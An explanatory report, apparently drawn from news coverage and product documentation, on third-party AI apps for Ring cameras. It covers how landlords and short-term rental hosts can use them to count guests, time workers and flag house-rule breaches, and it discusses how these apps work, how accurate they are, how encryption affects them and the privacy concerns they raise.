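# Third-party AI apps for Ring cameras and the monitoring of tenants, guests and workers by landlords

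## What did the November 2026 report find, and what are Ring apps?

Ring, which Amazon owns, sells video doorbells and security cameras whose footage customers view through a phone app. In 2026 it opened the Ring Appstore inside that app, where customers in the United States can connect their cameras to software from other companies. These third-party apps analyse what the cameras pick up, often with AI, for purposes ranging from pool safety to detecting shoplifting. Some serve landlords, for example by estimating how many people have come through a front door and sending an alert when the number looks too high.

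The news site International Business Times UK published *Ring's Little-Known AI Apps Let Landlords Monitor Tenants* (Puri, 2026) on 2 November 2026. The article reported that third-party apps for Ring cameras can count guests, track workers and flag "house rule violations". It also covered apps for lawns, pets and wildlife, and said subscriptions cost up to $10 a month. Puri listed privacy, consent, accuracy and legal responsibility as concerns. According to a photo caption, an app's disclosures do not guarantee legal compliance.

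The word "let" in the headline describes a capability. Showing that a landlord has used one of these apps on a tenant would require separate evidence. The capability is easy to confirm from Ring's own store, which includes an app from Minut, a company that monitors noise and occupancy in rental homes. Ring's *Minut* listing advertised alerts for "signs of parties or over-occupancy" before the app was available. It also offered hosts a way to verify how much time cleaning and maintenance staff spend at a property.

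### What a Ring camera records and what an app adds

A Ring doorbell or camera detects motion, alerts the customer's phone and shows live video. The customer can also talk through it to whoever is at the door. Live video and two-way talk are free (Yardeni, 2026, *Why your Ring camera is still useful without a subscription*), but many other features require a subscription. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review*, the BBC requested personal data and learned that Ring also logs when someone rings the bell, when the customer speaks to a visitor remotely and when the customer zooms in on a video.

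Ring's paid service already includes some of the AI features that sound new in the third-party apps. A sample alert on Ring's page about its AI features names a person, Amanda, and describes someone on the pathway holding a brown and white dog. An account owner with the right subscription can therefore get a written description of an arrival, sometimes with a name, without installing a third-party app.

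A third-party app analyses the same footage for a more specialised purpose, and often combines it with a second source of information. For rentals, that source is the booking calendar. Minut (2026) gives the example of a doorbell alert, which means something different to a host who can also see whether guests have checked in and how loud the property has been. Ring's own AI can describe four people on a doorstep, while software that also has the booking details can treat them as two more people than the host agreed to.

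Connecting an app takes a few minutes. The customer picks one in the store, taps "Connect App", chooses a plan if the app has one, selects which cameras it may use and then signs in to an account with the developer. After that, the developer's systems receive data from those cameras. According to Amazon's *Ring Appstore API Release Notes* (2026), a developer can obtain live video, past recordings, still images, a history of events, and immediate notices of motion and doorbell presses. Some or all of the footage therefore reaches a second company with its own privacy policy and security.

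Customers can turn off an app's access to individual cameras, pause its access to all of them, or remove the app. Removing the app stops the flow of new data, but Ring warns that customers might have to delete their account with the developer themselves, in the developer's app.

A change to Ring's encryption could disrupt much of this. In August 2026 Wilmot (2026), in *Ring is changing how it protects your security camera footage*, reported that a new standard, Throw Away the Key, would become the default for Ring users worldwide. According to the September entry in Amazon's release notes, during the initial rollout a camera with this encryption still appears to a connected app, but the app cannot read the recordings, snapshots or live streams it requests. Ring's stricter option, end-to-end encryption, hides the camera from the app entirely. Unless Ring finds a way to give apps readable video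 under the new default, an app that counts people by analysing footage will fail on a growing share of cameras. By October Ring had only given developers a way to check whether a camera's video is encrypted before they try to process it.

### Who controls the camera, and who appears on it

Only the primary account owner for a location can use the Ring Appstore, not "shared users" (people with whom the owner has shared access to a camera). In a rental, then, who can connect an app depends on whose name is on the Ring account.

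A landlord who installs a doorbell at a rented house and keeps the account can connect an app to it. A tenant with shared access can watch the video but cannot open the store to add or remove apps. If the tenant bought the doorbell and set up the account, the tenant can connect apps, and the landlord has no access unless the tenant grants it. Puri's headline is based on the assumption that the landlord installed the doorbell and kept the account.

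Some landlords rent homes to tenants under a lease. Others are hosts, who let properties to guests for a few nights or weeks, for example through Airbnb. A front-door camera also records delivery drivers, children and tenants' visitors.

The workers in Puri's summary could be employees in a shop or workshop, or people working at a rental. Those at a rental are mostly cleaners and repair staff, whose time on site a host may want to check against an invoice. When Ring (2026) announced the app store, it mentioned Visionify, an app that detects whether staff are wearing protective equipment, whether someone has fallen and whether anyone has entered a restricted area. Amazon also invites developers of "business analytics" and "workplace automation" to build for the store, so monitoring people at work was part of the plan from early on.

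Each app's developer writes it, runs it and sets its price. Ring reviews the app before listing it publicly, a step called certification, and sells it. Under Amazon's *Ring Appstore Schedule*, the contract that developers accept, Ring is the developer's sales agent and the developer is the seller of record, "solely responsible" for the product and for supporting its users. Ring decides which apps appear and can restrict any that might harm end users, which in this contract means the customers who buy the app. People on camera are not parties to the contract, and it does not settle what a landlord owes them, which is a large part of the legal responsibility that worries Puri.

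### How the store grew and how it makes money

Ring announced the Appstore on 6 January 2026 and opened early access for developers the same day. It presented the store as a way to get more out of cameras that people already owned, since customers review only a fraction of their footage. The first apps it named were unrelated to rentals. The business apps were Visionify, Spacture AI, which detects shoplifting, and Lumeo, which can count the people waiting in line outside a store. The home apps included one that warns when a toddler or a pet approaches a pool, one that looks for unusual behaviour in dogs, and one for pool maintenance.

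The store was open by April 2026. Amazon's release notes date the general availability of the developer tools to 21 April 2025, but the year is evidently a mistake for 2026, because Ring did not announce the store until January 2026. Also in April, Localogy's *Ring Gets Closer to Becoming the Next Local Media & Commerce Platform* (2026) described letting outside developers build things for a platform's users as a familiar move once the platform reaches a certain level of use. In its January announcement, Ring had offered developers a market of "millions of Ring customers", but that figure does not show how many customers have connected an app or how many of those are landlords.

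On 13 May, Minut announced that it had joined the store as the first app built for rentals. In July, Ring added private apps, which a developer can make for up to five named Ring accounts. These apps do not need certification and never appear in the public listings, so a survey of the store would miss them. By the autumn, Ring was paying to attract more developers. GadgetBond's *Ring launches $500,000 Appstore Challenge for college students* (2026) describes a contest for US students with four prizes, the largest $250,000, and a deadline of 20 November.

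Amazon's *Ring Appstore Program Requirements* list the United States as the only approved territory, and a developer needs Ring's written permission to sell anywhere else. Puri's article ran on a British site, but landlords in Britain are outside the approved market.

Ring earns a 10% commission on each sale made through its billing system. The requirements give the example of a $10 app, which is also the top price in Puri's article. With 7% sales tax, the customer pays $10.70, Ring takes $1.00, and the developer is left with $9.00 before any other charges. Developers may sell subscriptions only by the month, so over a year one such customer brings in $12 in commission for Ring and $108 for the developer.

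Ring probably has less interest in the commission than in selling its own subscriptions. Every customer who connects an app must also have a paid Ring subscription, and a landlord who relies on an app has a reason to keep paying for both. Monitoring a rental may cost more than $10 a month. Minut's app requires a subscription to Minut's own service, and Ring charges no commission on sales made outside its billing system. Some subscriptions cover only one camera or location, so a landlord with several properties may need several subscriptions. These sums are still small compared with a month's rent, and cost alone is unlikely to deter many landlords.

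### Tenants and guests

Puri's headline describes landlords monitoring "tenants" and counting "guests", but the rental products that work with Ring cameras are for hosts and their short-term guests. Minut describes its app as a link between Ring devices and "short-term rental workflows". The app sends alerts tied to check-in, check-out and cleaning between stays, and it lets guests see who is at the door during their booking.

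Other products are aimed at the same buyers. The *Vacation Rental Technologies* page on Apple's App Store describes an iPhone app that analyses Ring doorbell video to count the people entering a short-term rental and notifies the host of an "occupancy violation". The developer says the app uses facial recognition. It had one customer rating, which suggests that few people used it. ProhostAI lets short-term hosts assign Ring doorbells and outdoor cameras to their listings and keeps a timeline of events for each device. ProhostAI says its focus is on entrances and "not on watching guests".

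Hosts who let a house for six people and live an hour away may fear that thirty will turn up. They can compare the count at the door with the number the guest agreed to when paying. AARP's *Airbnb Bans Indoor Cameras*, a guide from the American organisation for older people, explains that Airbnb forbids indoor cameras in all its rentals and allows outdoor ones only where they do not intrude on places where people expect privacy. Doorbells fit within those limits more easily than most cameras do. Pain, who wrote Minut's instructions for connecting Ring devices, says doorbells are the only ones its integration supports, although Minut mentioned "doorbells and cameras" in its launch announcement.

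The situation is quite different when the same doorbell and software are used at a home under a year's lease. A guest who stays for three nights might pass the camera a dozen times. A tenant who goes out and comes back once a day passes it more than 700 times in a year, enough to show working hours, nights away and who visits how often. There is also no booking to compare with a count of people. A lease may limit who lives in the home, but a camera at the door cannot easily distinguish a new occupant from a partner who stays most weekends. Airbnb's camera policy does not cover tenants who did not rent through Airbnb.

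An alert can also have different consequences for guests and tenants. A guest wrongly accused of holding a party may lose the rest of a holiday and some money, while a tenant wrongly accused of moving in extra people could face a dispute over their home. Guests who dislike cameras can usually book somewhere else next time, but a landlord may install one halfway through a tenant's lease, when leaving means paying for a move.

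The word "tenants" in the headline could still be accurate. A doorbell works the same way whether the occupants are short-term guests or long-term tenants, and Ring's listing for Minut mentions short-term rentals and "shared spaces", which could include the entrance hall of an apartment building. A landlord with some technical help could also commission a private app for a handful of buildings. But a product sold to hosts is weak evidence of what landlords do to people on long leases, and the headline doesn't make that inference explicit.

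## What can the apps tell a landlord?

Together, the apps that work with Ring cameras can show a landlord when people arrive and leave, how many come through a door, how long a cleaner stayed and whether someone is hanging around on the front step. One app can also search recordings for other appearances of the same person. Minut and a few others are sold to people who let property. The rest are made for retail, home security or eldercare, and a landlord would have to adapt them.

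### What Minut gets from its sensor and what it gets from Ring

Minut sells a camera-free sensor that hosts put inside a rental, and software that shows its readings. According to Minut, the sensor monitors noise, occupancy, motion and temperature, and the software warns the host about noise or crowding. Minut's launch announcement for its Ring integration also lists humidity and smoking, though none of these functions depends on Ring.

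Once a host connects a Ring doorbell to Minut, its video, live view and motion notifications appear in Minut's software beside the indoor readings. The alerts about parties and over-occupancy that the listing offers may not use the Ring data, because Minut could produce them from the indoor sensor alone. Loud noise in a living room at one in the morning is also better evidence of a party than ten people on a doorstep at six in the evening, who may be leaving.

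In the announcement, Minut credits Ring with video, live view and motion events, and describes occupancy as something property managers were already monitoring through Minut. It doesn't mention software that counts people in Ring video, so the listing probably doesn't mean that the doorbell counts guests. More likely, the doorbell lets the host check an alert by looking at who came in.

Other features in Ring's listing probably rely more on the doorbell. Minut can combine data from the doorbell with the booking calendar for its check-in and check-out notices. Motion at the door on the afternoon a booking starts suggests that the guests have arrived. After they check out, the next person through the door is probably the cleaner.

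The check on cleaners' and maintenance workers' hours could work in the same way. If the doorbell detects someone arriving at 11:05 and leaving at 12:50, and the cleaner invoices for three hours, the host has a reason to query the bill. Minut does not explain how it measures the time, and the indoor motion sensor may contribute. The host already knows who was due to clean that day, so they can link the record to a particular worker even if the software never recognises a face.

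Guests can access the doorbell, including its motion history, through a web link that works only from check-in to check-out, so the host does not have to share a password. The host still sees more than the guests do, although Minut calls the arrangement "transparency in both directions". Guests can see the doorstep during their stay, while the host can also follow noise and occupancy readings from inside and keeps this access when the next guests arrive.

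### Guest counts and "house rule violations"

Puri's headline puts "House Rule Violations" in quotation marks, as if the phrase came from an app's marketing. The phrase does not appear in Ring's listings for Minut, Lumeo or Routines, or in Memories.ai's and ProhostAI's descriptions of their own products, so it is unclear which app it refers to. It could come from wording added later, since Ring's three listings date from before the apps were available, or from an app that none of these sources covers.

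The closest match is a free iPhone app from Vacation Rental Technologies, which is listed on Apple's App Store rather than Ring's Appstore and has the subtitle "Occupancy Violation Monitoring". Its copyright date is 2024, about two years before Ring announced the Appstore, so the idea of counting guests with a Ring doorbell is older than Ring's store. After an alert, the host can look at the guests the app detected.

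The app uses facial recognition, which could help it avoid counting someone twice when they go back to the car for another bag, but this also means it analyses the face of everyone who arrives. The privacy information on the app's page covers only contact and financial details, which the developer says are not linked to the user's identity, so a guest could not tell from it what happens to an image of their face.

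In Ring's store, the app that most clearly offers to count people is Lumeo, a general video-analysis service. Ring's *Lumeo* listing includes people counting and dashboards of visitor numbers but does not mention rentals. Camera-based counting and software for hosts are therefore available in separate products. A landlord who wants both together would have to set up Lumeo for a rental, use something like the older iPhone app, or pay a developer for a private app.

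### How a landlord could adapt Lumeo

Most of Lumeo's examples come from shops, warehouses and public spaces. Its tools can count people or cars entering and leaving a building, and the company suggests using these counts to find busy hours and plan staffing. They can also detect falls, smoke and illegal dumping. Lumeo says the tools are available in the Ring Appstore and work with indoor, outdoor, doorbell and floodlight cameras.

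According to *Ring Cameras*, Lumeo's guide from the invitation-only test period, Lumeo imports a short recording each time a camera detects motion and runs one or more "workflows" on it. For each camera, the customer chooses workflows from a library of templates or builds new ones, and can try them on an old recording first. A workflow can detect objects, answer questions about the recording, add figures to a dashboard or send an alert. Lumeo could process only these motion recordings during the test period, but it now also advertises live view and continuous recording.

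Custom workflows make Lumeo useful to a landlord with house rules. A landlord who forbids pets would not need a special pet-detection product, or Lumeo's permission, if customers can set up a workflow to check whether anyone in a recording has a dog. How reliable that check would be is a separate question.

A landlord could adapt Lumeo's ready-made loitering alert with even less effort. The customer marks an area and sets a time limit, and Lumeo sends an alert when people stay longer. Settings that might identify a group blocking a shop entrance would also pick up a tenant's teenage children sitting with their friends on the steps of an apartment building. It is unclear whether ProxView, another app associated with loitering alerts, offers the same feature or is in the Ring Appstore.

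Ring lets only the primary account owner connect an app, but this does not limit who can see Lumeo's results. Customers choose the email address that receives the alerts, so a landlord could send them to a property manager who has no access to the Ring account. Lumeo also stores recordings on its own servers, where customers can search, share and export them.

Lumeo's search tool goes furthest. A customer can describe someone's clothing or appearance, click on a person or face in a recording, or upload a picture, and Lumeo finds matching clips from any camera in the customer's network. Lumeo does not advertise a way to name the person. But a landlord who already knows that a tenant's partner visits could use one clear image to look for the partner's other visits, including at other buildings whose cameras are on the same Lumeo network. The same subscription may also cover far less invasive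 uses, such as counting customers in a shop.

### Apps that learn a household's habits

Routines is an eldercare app for people who worry about an older relative living alone. According to Ring's *Routines* listing, the app reports when a paid or family caregiver arrives and whether the caregiver is on time. It also summarises the relative's day, including when they got up. After 14 days it has a baseline of normal activity and sends alerts about changes such as a missed morning or unusual movement at night. Customers can add Routines' own sensors for more detail.

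In its description, Ring promises reassurance without "intrusive monitoring" but also offers an instant view of where the relative is. A family may well consider this a reasonable trade-off, particularly if the relative has agreed to it. The caregiver's position is different, because a notice that someone arrived 20 minutes late is a timekeeping record. It is much like the one Minut offers for cleaners, and either could fit Puri's description of apps that "track workers".

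A landlord would get less from Routines than a family does, since finding out when someone gets up generally requires a camera or sensor inside the home. But the app is compatible with doorbells, and if its baseline works with only a doorbell, two weeks of data could show when a tenant usually leaves and comes back. The app would then alert the landlord to exceptions. A landlord might want these alerts out of concern for a frail tenant who has not come out for two days, but they would also reveal that a healthy tenant had spent the night elsewhere.

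Memories.ai looks for patterns in a more open-ended way. Its chief executive, Shen, announced in *Giving Cameras Memory* that it was available in the Ring Appstore for homes and businesses. The software compresses continuous footage into a searchable form, indexes it by time and context, and retrieves moments that seem relevant. It also learns what is typical for a camera so that it can point out anything unusual. Shen's example of a typical event is a delivery that comes at about the same time each week.

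Shen says that Memories.ai does not use facial recognition, does not sell or share user data, and gives users full control over what it stores. If the landlord owns the account, the landlord has that control and the tenant does not. The lack of facial recognition limits what the app can reveal, but it may still reveal a lot about a small household. Software that can detect the pattern of a weekly delivery might also detect that the same car is outside every Friday night, and the landlord may know whose car it is.

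A landlord could use even a lawn app to enforce house rules. *7 Things You Didn't Know Your Camera Doorbell Could Do* (Schwartz, 2026) describes LawnWatch, which uses AI to look for pet waste, stray pets, trash and toys in a yard. Schwartz recommends it to homeowners, especially those whose homeowners' association checks how the yard looks. A landlord who forbids pets or requires tenants to keep the yard tidy could use the same alerts as they are. Puri's article covers lawn and pet apps alongside those for rentals, and the two groups may overlap more than they seem to.

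### ProhostAI's record of arrivals

ProhostAI sells software for managing short-term rentals. Hosts connect Ring through the software's settings, according to ProhostAI's guide *Cameras & Doorbells*, updated in June 2026. The instructions do not involve the Ring Appstore, and it is unclear whether ProhostAI is also listed there. Someone who looked for landlord apps only in Ring's store could miss it.

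ProhostAI's timeline for each device shows motion, doorbell presses and still images. The company does not advertise a guest count, and it says it does not monitor audio or the inside of the home. A host who wants to know how many people arrived has to count them in the images.

The timeline still makes checking much easier than watching hours of video. ProhostAI also keeps copies of images that would otherwise be lost soon after the event, which helps a host who discovers damage a week after a stay. It also means that pictures of guests, visitors and delivery drivers stay longer in another company's system. ProhostAI says it keeps cameras pointed at exterior and shared spaces, but this depends on where the host puts them.

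### Comparing the apps

The table below covers the apps that a landlord could use to monitor people. The prices exclude the Ring subscription.

| App | Connection to Ring | What it takes in | What it reports | App price | Intended buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minut | Ring Appstore | Doorbell video and motion, bookings, indoor sensor readings | Check-ins and check-outs, possible parties or over-occupancy, time workers spend on site | Needs a Minut subscription; no price in the listing | Short-term hosts and property managers |
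| Lumeo | Ring Appstore | Motion recordings, live and continuous video | People counts, loitering, falls, clips matching a person | Not shown | Mainly businesses |
| Memories.ai | Ring Appstore | Continuous footage | Searchable history, usual patterns, unusual events | Not shown | Homes and businesses |
| Routines | Ring Appstore listing from before launch | Ring camera or doorbell activity, optional sensors | Caregiver arrivals, daily summaries, changes in routine | Not shown | Families of older people |
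| ProhostAI | ProhostAI's own settings | Motion, doorbell presses, still images | Timeline of activity at each entrance | Not shown | Short-term hosts |
| Vacation Rental Technologies | Separate iPhone app | Ring doorbell video | Number of guests, occupancy violations | Free | Short-term hosts |

The missing prices make it hard to tell which apps Puri had in mind when giving a top price of $10 a month. Ring says some apps are free, sometimes with limited features, while others charge a subscription or offer a free trial first.

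The apps have four kinds of function: counting people, timing their movements, describing their behaviour and identifying them. Of the apps in the table, only Lumeo and Vacation Rental Technologies explicitly offer to count people from camera video. Lumeo's visitor totals may overstate the number of guests, since one guest who goes out and comes back can add two entries to the day's total. Minut offers an over-occupancy warning, which is less specific than a headcount and may come from its indoor sensor.

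Timing is more widely available. Minut, Routines and ProhostAI all offer it in some form, partly because it needs little more than a motion alert and a clock. Ring says most apps in its store rely on motion or doorbell events. Timing may also reveal the most about a tenant who passes the camera hundreds of times a year.

Several apps advertise alerts that describe behaviour: Lumeo for falls and loitering, Minut for signs of a party, Routines for changes in daily activity and Memories.ai for anything unusual. A house-rule alert usually combines a description or a count with a limit the landlord has chosen. Minut comes closest to selling such alerts ready-made, while Lumeo supplies the tools to build them.

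Few of the apps advertise ways of identifying people. Vacation Rental Technologies uses facial recognition to count guests, and Lumeo can find other clips of a person from a face or picture. Memories.ai rules out facial recognition, and Minut, Routines and ProhostAI do not advertise it in their Ring integrations. Landlords can often work out who someone is anyway, by checking a booking or cleaning schedule or by recognising a tenant in the video. Ring's own alerts can also include a person's name.

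## How does an app turn doorbell video into a guest count or a rule alert?

A guest count begins when the doorbell detects motion. Ring notifies the developer's server, which fetches a video or a still image, and the developer's AI model checks it for people. The app then adjusts its count and alerts the landlord if the count is above the limit. Ring says on its site for developers that it "provides the pixels" and they add their own models and rules.

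Ring also suggests apps that developers might build, including "visitor logging and access control" for property management and time and attendance checks for businesses. It lists customer counting under retail and hospitality, a category that could include short-term rentals.

### How the owner gives an app access

Before an app receives any data, the account owner has to approve a list of what it will get by tapping "Agree and Continue". According to Ring's *Understanding How Third-Party Developer Apps Use Your Data*, the list depends on what the developer says the app needs. The other people who appear on the camera have no part in this process.

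Ring sends the developer's server a single-use code that expires after 60 seconds, rather than the owner's password. The server exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that it must attach to every later request for data. According to Ring's technical documentation, the token covers only the devices and operations that the owner has authorised.

An access token lasts about four hours. The server also gets a refresh token, which lasts about 30 days, and can exchange it for a new pair of tokens. As long as the server keeps renewing the tokens, the app stays connected without another approval. A landlord could connect an app before one tenant moves in and leave it running for the next three tenants. Removing the app cancels the tokens.

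The event history that Ring gives an app starts when the owner approves the app. A landlord who connects an app in June cannot use that history to reconstruct a tenant's movements in May, although Ring's own app may still have saved recordings from that month.

Private apps use the same process, and Ring's *FAQ & Certification Best Practices* now lists their limit as 10 accounts, up from five. Some rental software may use a different process. In August, Amazon published instructions for invited developers whose customers start on the developer's own website or app instead of in the Ring Appstore. This would suit a company like ProhostAI, whose hosts connect Ring through ProhostAI's settings, but it is unclear whether ProhostAI uses it.

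### From motion at the door to a picture

The doorbell reports motion only inside motion zones, the areas that the owner has marked in the Ring app. Third-party apps can read these zones but cannot change them. If the zone at a rented house covers only the front step, a guest who cuts across the lawn to a side door will not trigger an event.

When the guests reach the step, Ring sends the developer's server a webhook, an automatic message to a web address that the developer has registered. The message identifies the Ring account and the device, and gives the time of the motion and a label. The label is "motion" unless the owner has turned on Smart Alerts, Ring's own detection feature, in which case it can be "human", "vehicle", "package_delivery" or "other_motion".

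A group of four guests gets the same "human" label as one guest. The label also does not show who they are or whether they are arriving or leaving, so an app that counts people has to analyze the images.

The developer's server has five seconds to confirm that it received the message. If it doesn't, Ring resends the message up to six times, with the last attempt more than an hour after the first. A fault on the developer's server could delay an alert until a party is nearly over. Retries can also create duplicates, so Ring tells developers to check the ID on each message. An app that skipped this check could count the same four guests twice.

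The server can then request a recorded clip, a still image or a live stream. A still image shows how many people are on the step at one moment, but only a clip or a live stream shows which way they are walking. Ring ends each live stream after 30 seconds on battery-powered devices and 60 seconds on wired ones. If the guests take two minutes to carry in their luggage, an app using a battery-powered doorbell would need at least four streams to cover it. It would also have to match the people in one stream with those in the next, or it might count someone twice.

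According to Ring's developer site, live video has no audio, but this seems to be out of date. Under the newer technical documentation, developers can choose to receive sound from the device. An app can count people without sound, but if the developer chooses to receive it, conversations on the doorstep could reach them too. Sound travels only from the device to the app, so the app cannot use the stream to talk to guests.

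Since 8 June 2026, all video and images that apps receive have carried a watermark with Ring's logo, the device's ID, the app's name and the time. Developers cannot remove it, and Amazon warned that some might need to retrain their AI models because of it. The watermark could help trace a leaked picture to the app that received it.

### Counting people at the door

Once the app has a video, it can count people in four steps. This is a common way to count people at a door, but individual apps may vary it.

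The app first runs an object detector, a model that finds particular kinds of object in an image and draws a box around each one. If four guests are on the path, it should draw four boxes labelled "person". The software company Fora Soft recommends detectors over vision-language models for live video and exact counts. It lists YOLO ("You Only Look Once") as the most common family of detectors.

The detector treats each frame separately, so four boxes in one frame and four in the next could mark the same four people or eight different ones. A second program, called a tracker, links the boxes across frames, mainly by their position and movement, and gives each person a temporary number. Stream, which sells video tools to developers, suggests running the detector about twice a second and using a tracker that needs less computing power, run 30 times a second, to follow people in the frames between.

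Next, the app needs a rule for when someone has gone inside. The developer or the landlord draws a line across the picture near the door. The app records an entry when a person's path crosses the line towards the house, and an exit when it crosses the other way. A delivery driver who walks up to the door and leaves again adds one entry and one exit, so the count ends up unchanged.

Doorbell cameras are awkward for counting people in and out because they usually sit beside the door and face the street. The doorway is out of view, so the app has to infer that someone went in when they walk up and disappear at the edge of the picture. Someone leaving may be several steps down the path before the camera gets a clear view of them, and by then they have their back to it. The app also misses anyone who uses a door without a camera.

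A door sensor could help by showing whether the door opened when someone reached the step. In August, Ring began giving developers early access to data from its door and window sensors, but apps that use this access cannot yet go on general sale.

The last step is arithmetic. The app starts at zero when the house is empty and calculates:

occupancy = entries − exits

The app then compares its count with the number of guests in the booking. Ring does not supply that number, so the landlord has to enter it or connect a booking calendar.

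One missed exit is enough to cause a false alarm. For example, a booking allows four guests, and all four have arrived. Two go out for dinner, but the app records only one leaving. Both then come back.

| What happens | Entries so far | Exits so far | App's count | People actually inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four guests arrive | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Two go out, and the app misses one | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
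| Both come back | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The count of five is above the limit, so the landlord gets an alert about a guest who does not exist. The mistake happened when the two guests left, but nothing looked wrong until they returned. A landlord who checks the latest video will see two people walking in, which seems to fit the alert. To find the error, the landlord would have to check the earlier video and notice that two people left.

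The count then stays one too high until someone resets it or another mistake cancels the error. If all four guests go out the next morning and the app records every exit, it will still show one person in an empty house. For a short-term rental, the obvious time to reset the count is between check-out and the next check-in. A year's lease has no such gap, so errors could build up for months.

Waiting 15 minutes before sending an alert could prevent alerts about friends who drop by briefly, but a missed exit would still leave the count too high after 15 minutes. The landlord could instead set the alert to go off at seven people when the booking is for four. That would prevent false alerts from one or two missed exits, but the app would also send no alert for two extra guests. Missed entries make the count too low, so if five guests arrive and the app misses one, it shows four and sends no alert.

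An app can count how many different people have arrived, which doesn't require it to detect exits. Vacation Rental Technologies' app may do this with facial recognition. A simpler method is to report the largest number of people visible at once. Six people in one frame are good evidence that at least six came to the door, and missed exits don't affect the count. But this method undercounts a large group that arrives in pairs, and it doesn't show whether everyone went inside.

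One of Ring's free sample apps gives developers some of the basic code, for drawing boxes over live video and mapping movement across frames. The app's three built-in video tools do not include a people counter, so a developer would still have to add the detector, the line and the arithmetic.

### Checking a rule written in words

Once the app has a count, it can easily compare it with an occupancy limit. For a rule such as "no pets", a developer could use a detector trained to find cats and dogs, but a ban on bicycles in the hallway would need a detector that can find bicycles. A vision-language model is more flexible because it takes an image and a question in ordinary language.

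The landlord might type "no pets" into the app, which turns the rule into a question such as "Is there a dog, cat or other pet in this picture?" When the doorbell next detects motion, the developer's server sends the question and a few frames to the model. If the answer is yes, the app sends a house-rule alert, perhaps with the picture and a short description.

A user changes a rule by rewording the instruction given to the app. Security Sales & Integration's *How Vision System AIs Are Shifting from Classification to Understanding* gives the example of a shop, a warehouse and a school district that use the same hardware with different instructions. A landlord could do the same with two houses, checking for pets at one and bicycles at the other.

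The model can only detect what is in the picture. A dog on the step may belong to a visitor who stays for ten minutes, or it may be an assistance animal that a no-pets rule does not cover. Rules on smoking and subletting are even harder to check, because a doorbell cannot show whether someone is smoking in the bedroom, and a stranger with a suitcase could be a subtenant or the tenant's brother. The landlord still has to decide whether anyone has broken a rule.

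Running a vision-language model on all the video would also be expensive. Fora Soft recommends these models for features that process fewer than about 100,000 frames a month and for which a delay of at least a second per answer is acceptable. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 100,000 frames in less than an hour.

Most apps therefore need to discard uninteresting frames first. Ring recommends "a tiered CV (computer vision) funnel" in its developer guidelines, which Amazon summarises in its release notes. The app starts with the checks that need the least computation and uses the most computationally demanding model only on what is left. For a pet rule, the app could ignore events that Ring has labelled "vehicle", run a small detector on a few frames from the others, and send a frame to the vision-language model only if the detector finds an animal.

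The savings can be large. Suppose a doorbell has 40 motion events a day and the app sends three frames from each to the vision-language model. That comes to 3,600 frames in a 30-day month, so 28 doorbells would exceed Fora Soft's threshold. If the cheaper checks removed nine events out of ten, the same number of frames would cover about 280 doorbells. Filtering also means the app downloads fewer videos, which matters because Ring limits each developer to 100 requests a second across all of that developer's customers.

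The expensive model cannot correct an earlier filter's mistakes, because it never receives the discarded frames. For example, the filter may label a person walking a dog "human". An app that discarded events labeled "human" to save money would miss many of the dogs a landlord wants to find.

A vision-language model can also hallucinate, or describe something that is not in the picture. Amazon advises developers to check a model's output before customers see it. Its suggestions include blocking certain words, planning for output that fails a check, and using other information the app already has. For example, a rental app could check whether the guest has paid a pet fee before it reports a dog.

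Where the model runs affects who receives the pictures. Some newer security cameras can run a small vision-language model themselves, according to Security Sales & Integration, so they can analyze images without sending them elsewhere. An app in the Ring Appstore, however, gets its images through the developer's server. If the developer pays another company to run the model, that company also receives pictures of guests.

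### What encryption changes

The developer must be able to read the video to do any of this image analysis. In September 2026 Ring started rolling out Throw Away the Key encryption (TAKE), and third-party apps cannot yet read video encrypted with it.

Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (TAKE) (2026) explains that TAKE uses encryption keys that change every five minutes. Newer cameras encrypt the video themselves, while Ring encrypts video from older models when it reaches the company's servers. Ring keeps a copy of the keys for 24 hours, uses them for the features the owner has turned on, and then deletes them. The owner's phone has its own copy of the keys and can still play older recordings.

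Ring designed TAKE to work with its own AI features, such as Smart Alerts and written descriptions of videos, although some may not work with it until later in the rollout. A landlord could therefore lose a third-party guest count but still get Ring's descriptions of who is at the door.

Under end-to-end encryption, which hides a camera from apps altogether, Ring never has the keys.

| | Earlier default | TAKE, during the initial rollout | End-to-end encryption |
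|---|---|---|---|
| Can a connected app find the camera? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the app read its video? | Yes | No | No |
| Can Ring's own AI features analyse video in the cloud? | Yes | Yes, if compatible | No |
| Can people with shared access watch? | Yes | Yes | No |

TAKE probably does not stop every kind of monitoring. Ring's FAQ for developers does not mention any change to motion messages, so an app that uses them to record when a cleaner arrives may keep working after a guest counter has stopped.

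The guest counter may fail without an obvious error on a camera with TAKE enabled, because the app's request for video still appears to succeed. A poorly designed app could treat the unreadable file as a video with nobody in it and leave the count at zero. Developers can avoid this by checking the camera's encryption status first. Encrypting a camera does not cancel the app's subscription, so a landlord might keep paying for a count that no longer works.

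It is unclear how many cameras already use TAKE. Ring said in August that it would roll out TAKE in phases, and PPC Land (2026) noted that the announcement gave no completion date. Ring notifies customers when they are eligible to enrol, so some owners will still have the earlier encryption. In November, Ring was still working on third-party access to TAKE video, according to its developer FAQ.

Owners who have not enrolled in TAKE or turned on end-to-end encryption can use an app without switching anything off. Ring says cameras with TAKE will be "connectable again" once it adds support for apps, which implies that owners cannot connect them now. These owners can switch each camera between TAKE and end-to-end encryption, but Ring does not explain in the announcement whether they can return to the earlier default.

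Turning off end-to-end encryption may not let an app read a camera's video, because the camera may change to TAKE, and apps cannot read TAKE video during the initial rollout. The change also applies only to new recordings, so Ring still cannot read those made under end-to-end encryption.

Ring plans to let apps process live video and the most recent 24 hours of recordings from cameras with TAKE. That would be enough for guest counts and most house-rule alerts. It would be less useful to a landlord who discovers damage a week later and wants an app to search the footage, unless the app had saved a copy. TAKE does not protect copies a developer has already made, and Ring warns that developers may keep using data they received before the owner disconnected the app.

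These encryption settings give tenants little protection from a landlord who owns the Ring account. The landlord chooses the setting and can watch the video under either type of encryption. A tenant might ask for end-to-end encryption to keep third-party apps out, but a tenant with shared access to the doorbell would then be unable to watch its video.

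## How often would the counts and alerts be wrong?

It is unclear how accurate the rental apps are, or whether anyone has tested them independently. A good result for one app would be weak evidence about another, because each developer runs its own AI models on Ring's video. The closest evidence comes from tests of similar technology in other settings, such as cameras that count bus passengers and AI models that look for unusual events in home security videos. In these tests, the software often counted a few people or objects correctly when it had a clear view, but it did much worse in poor conditions and when it had to judge what people were doing.

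### Why doorbell video is difficult

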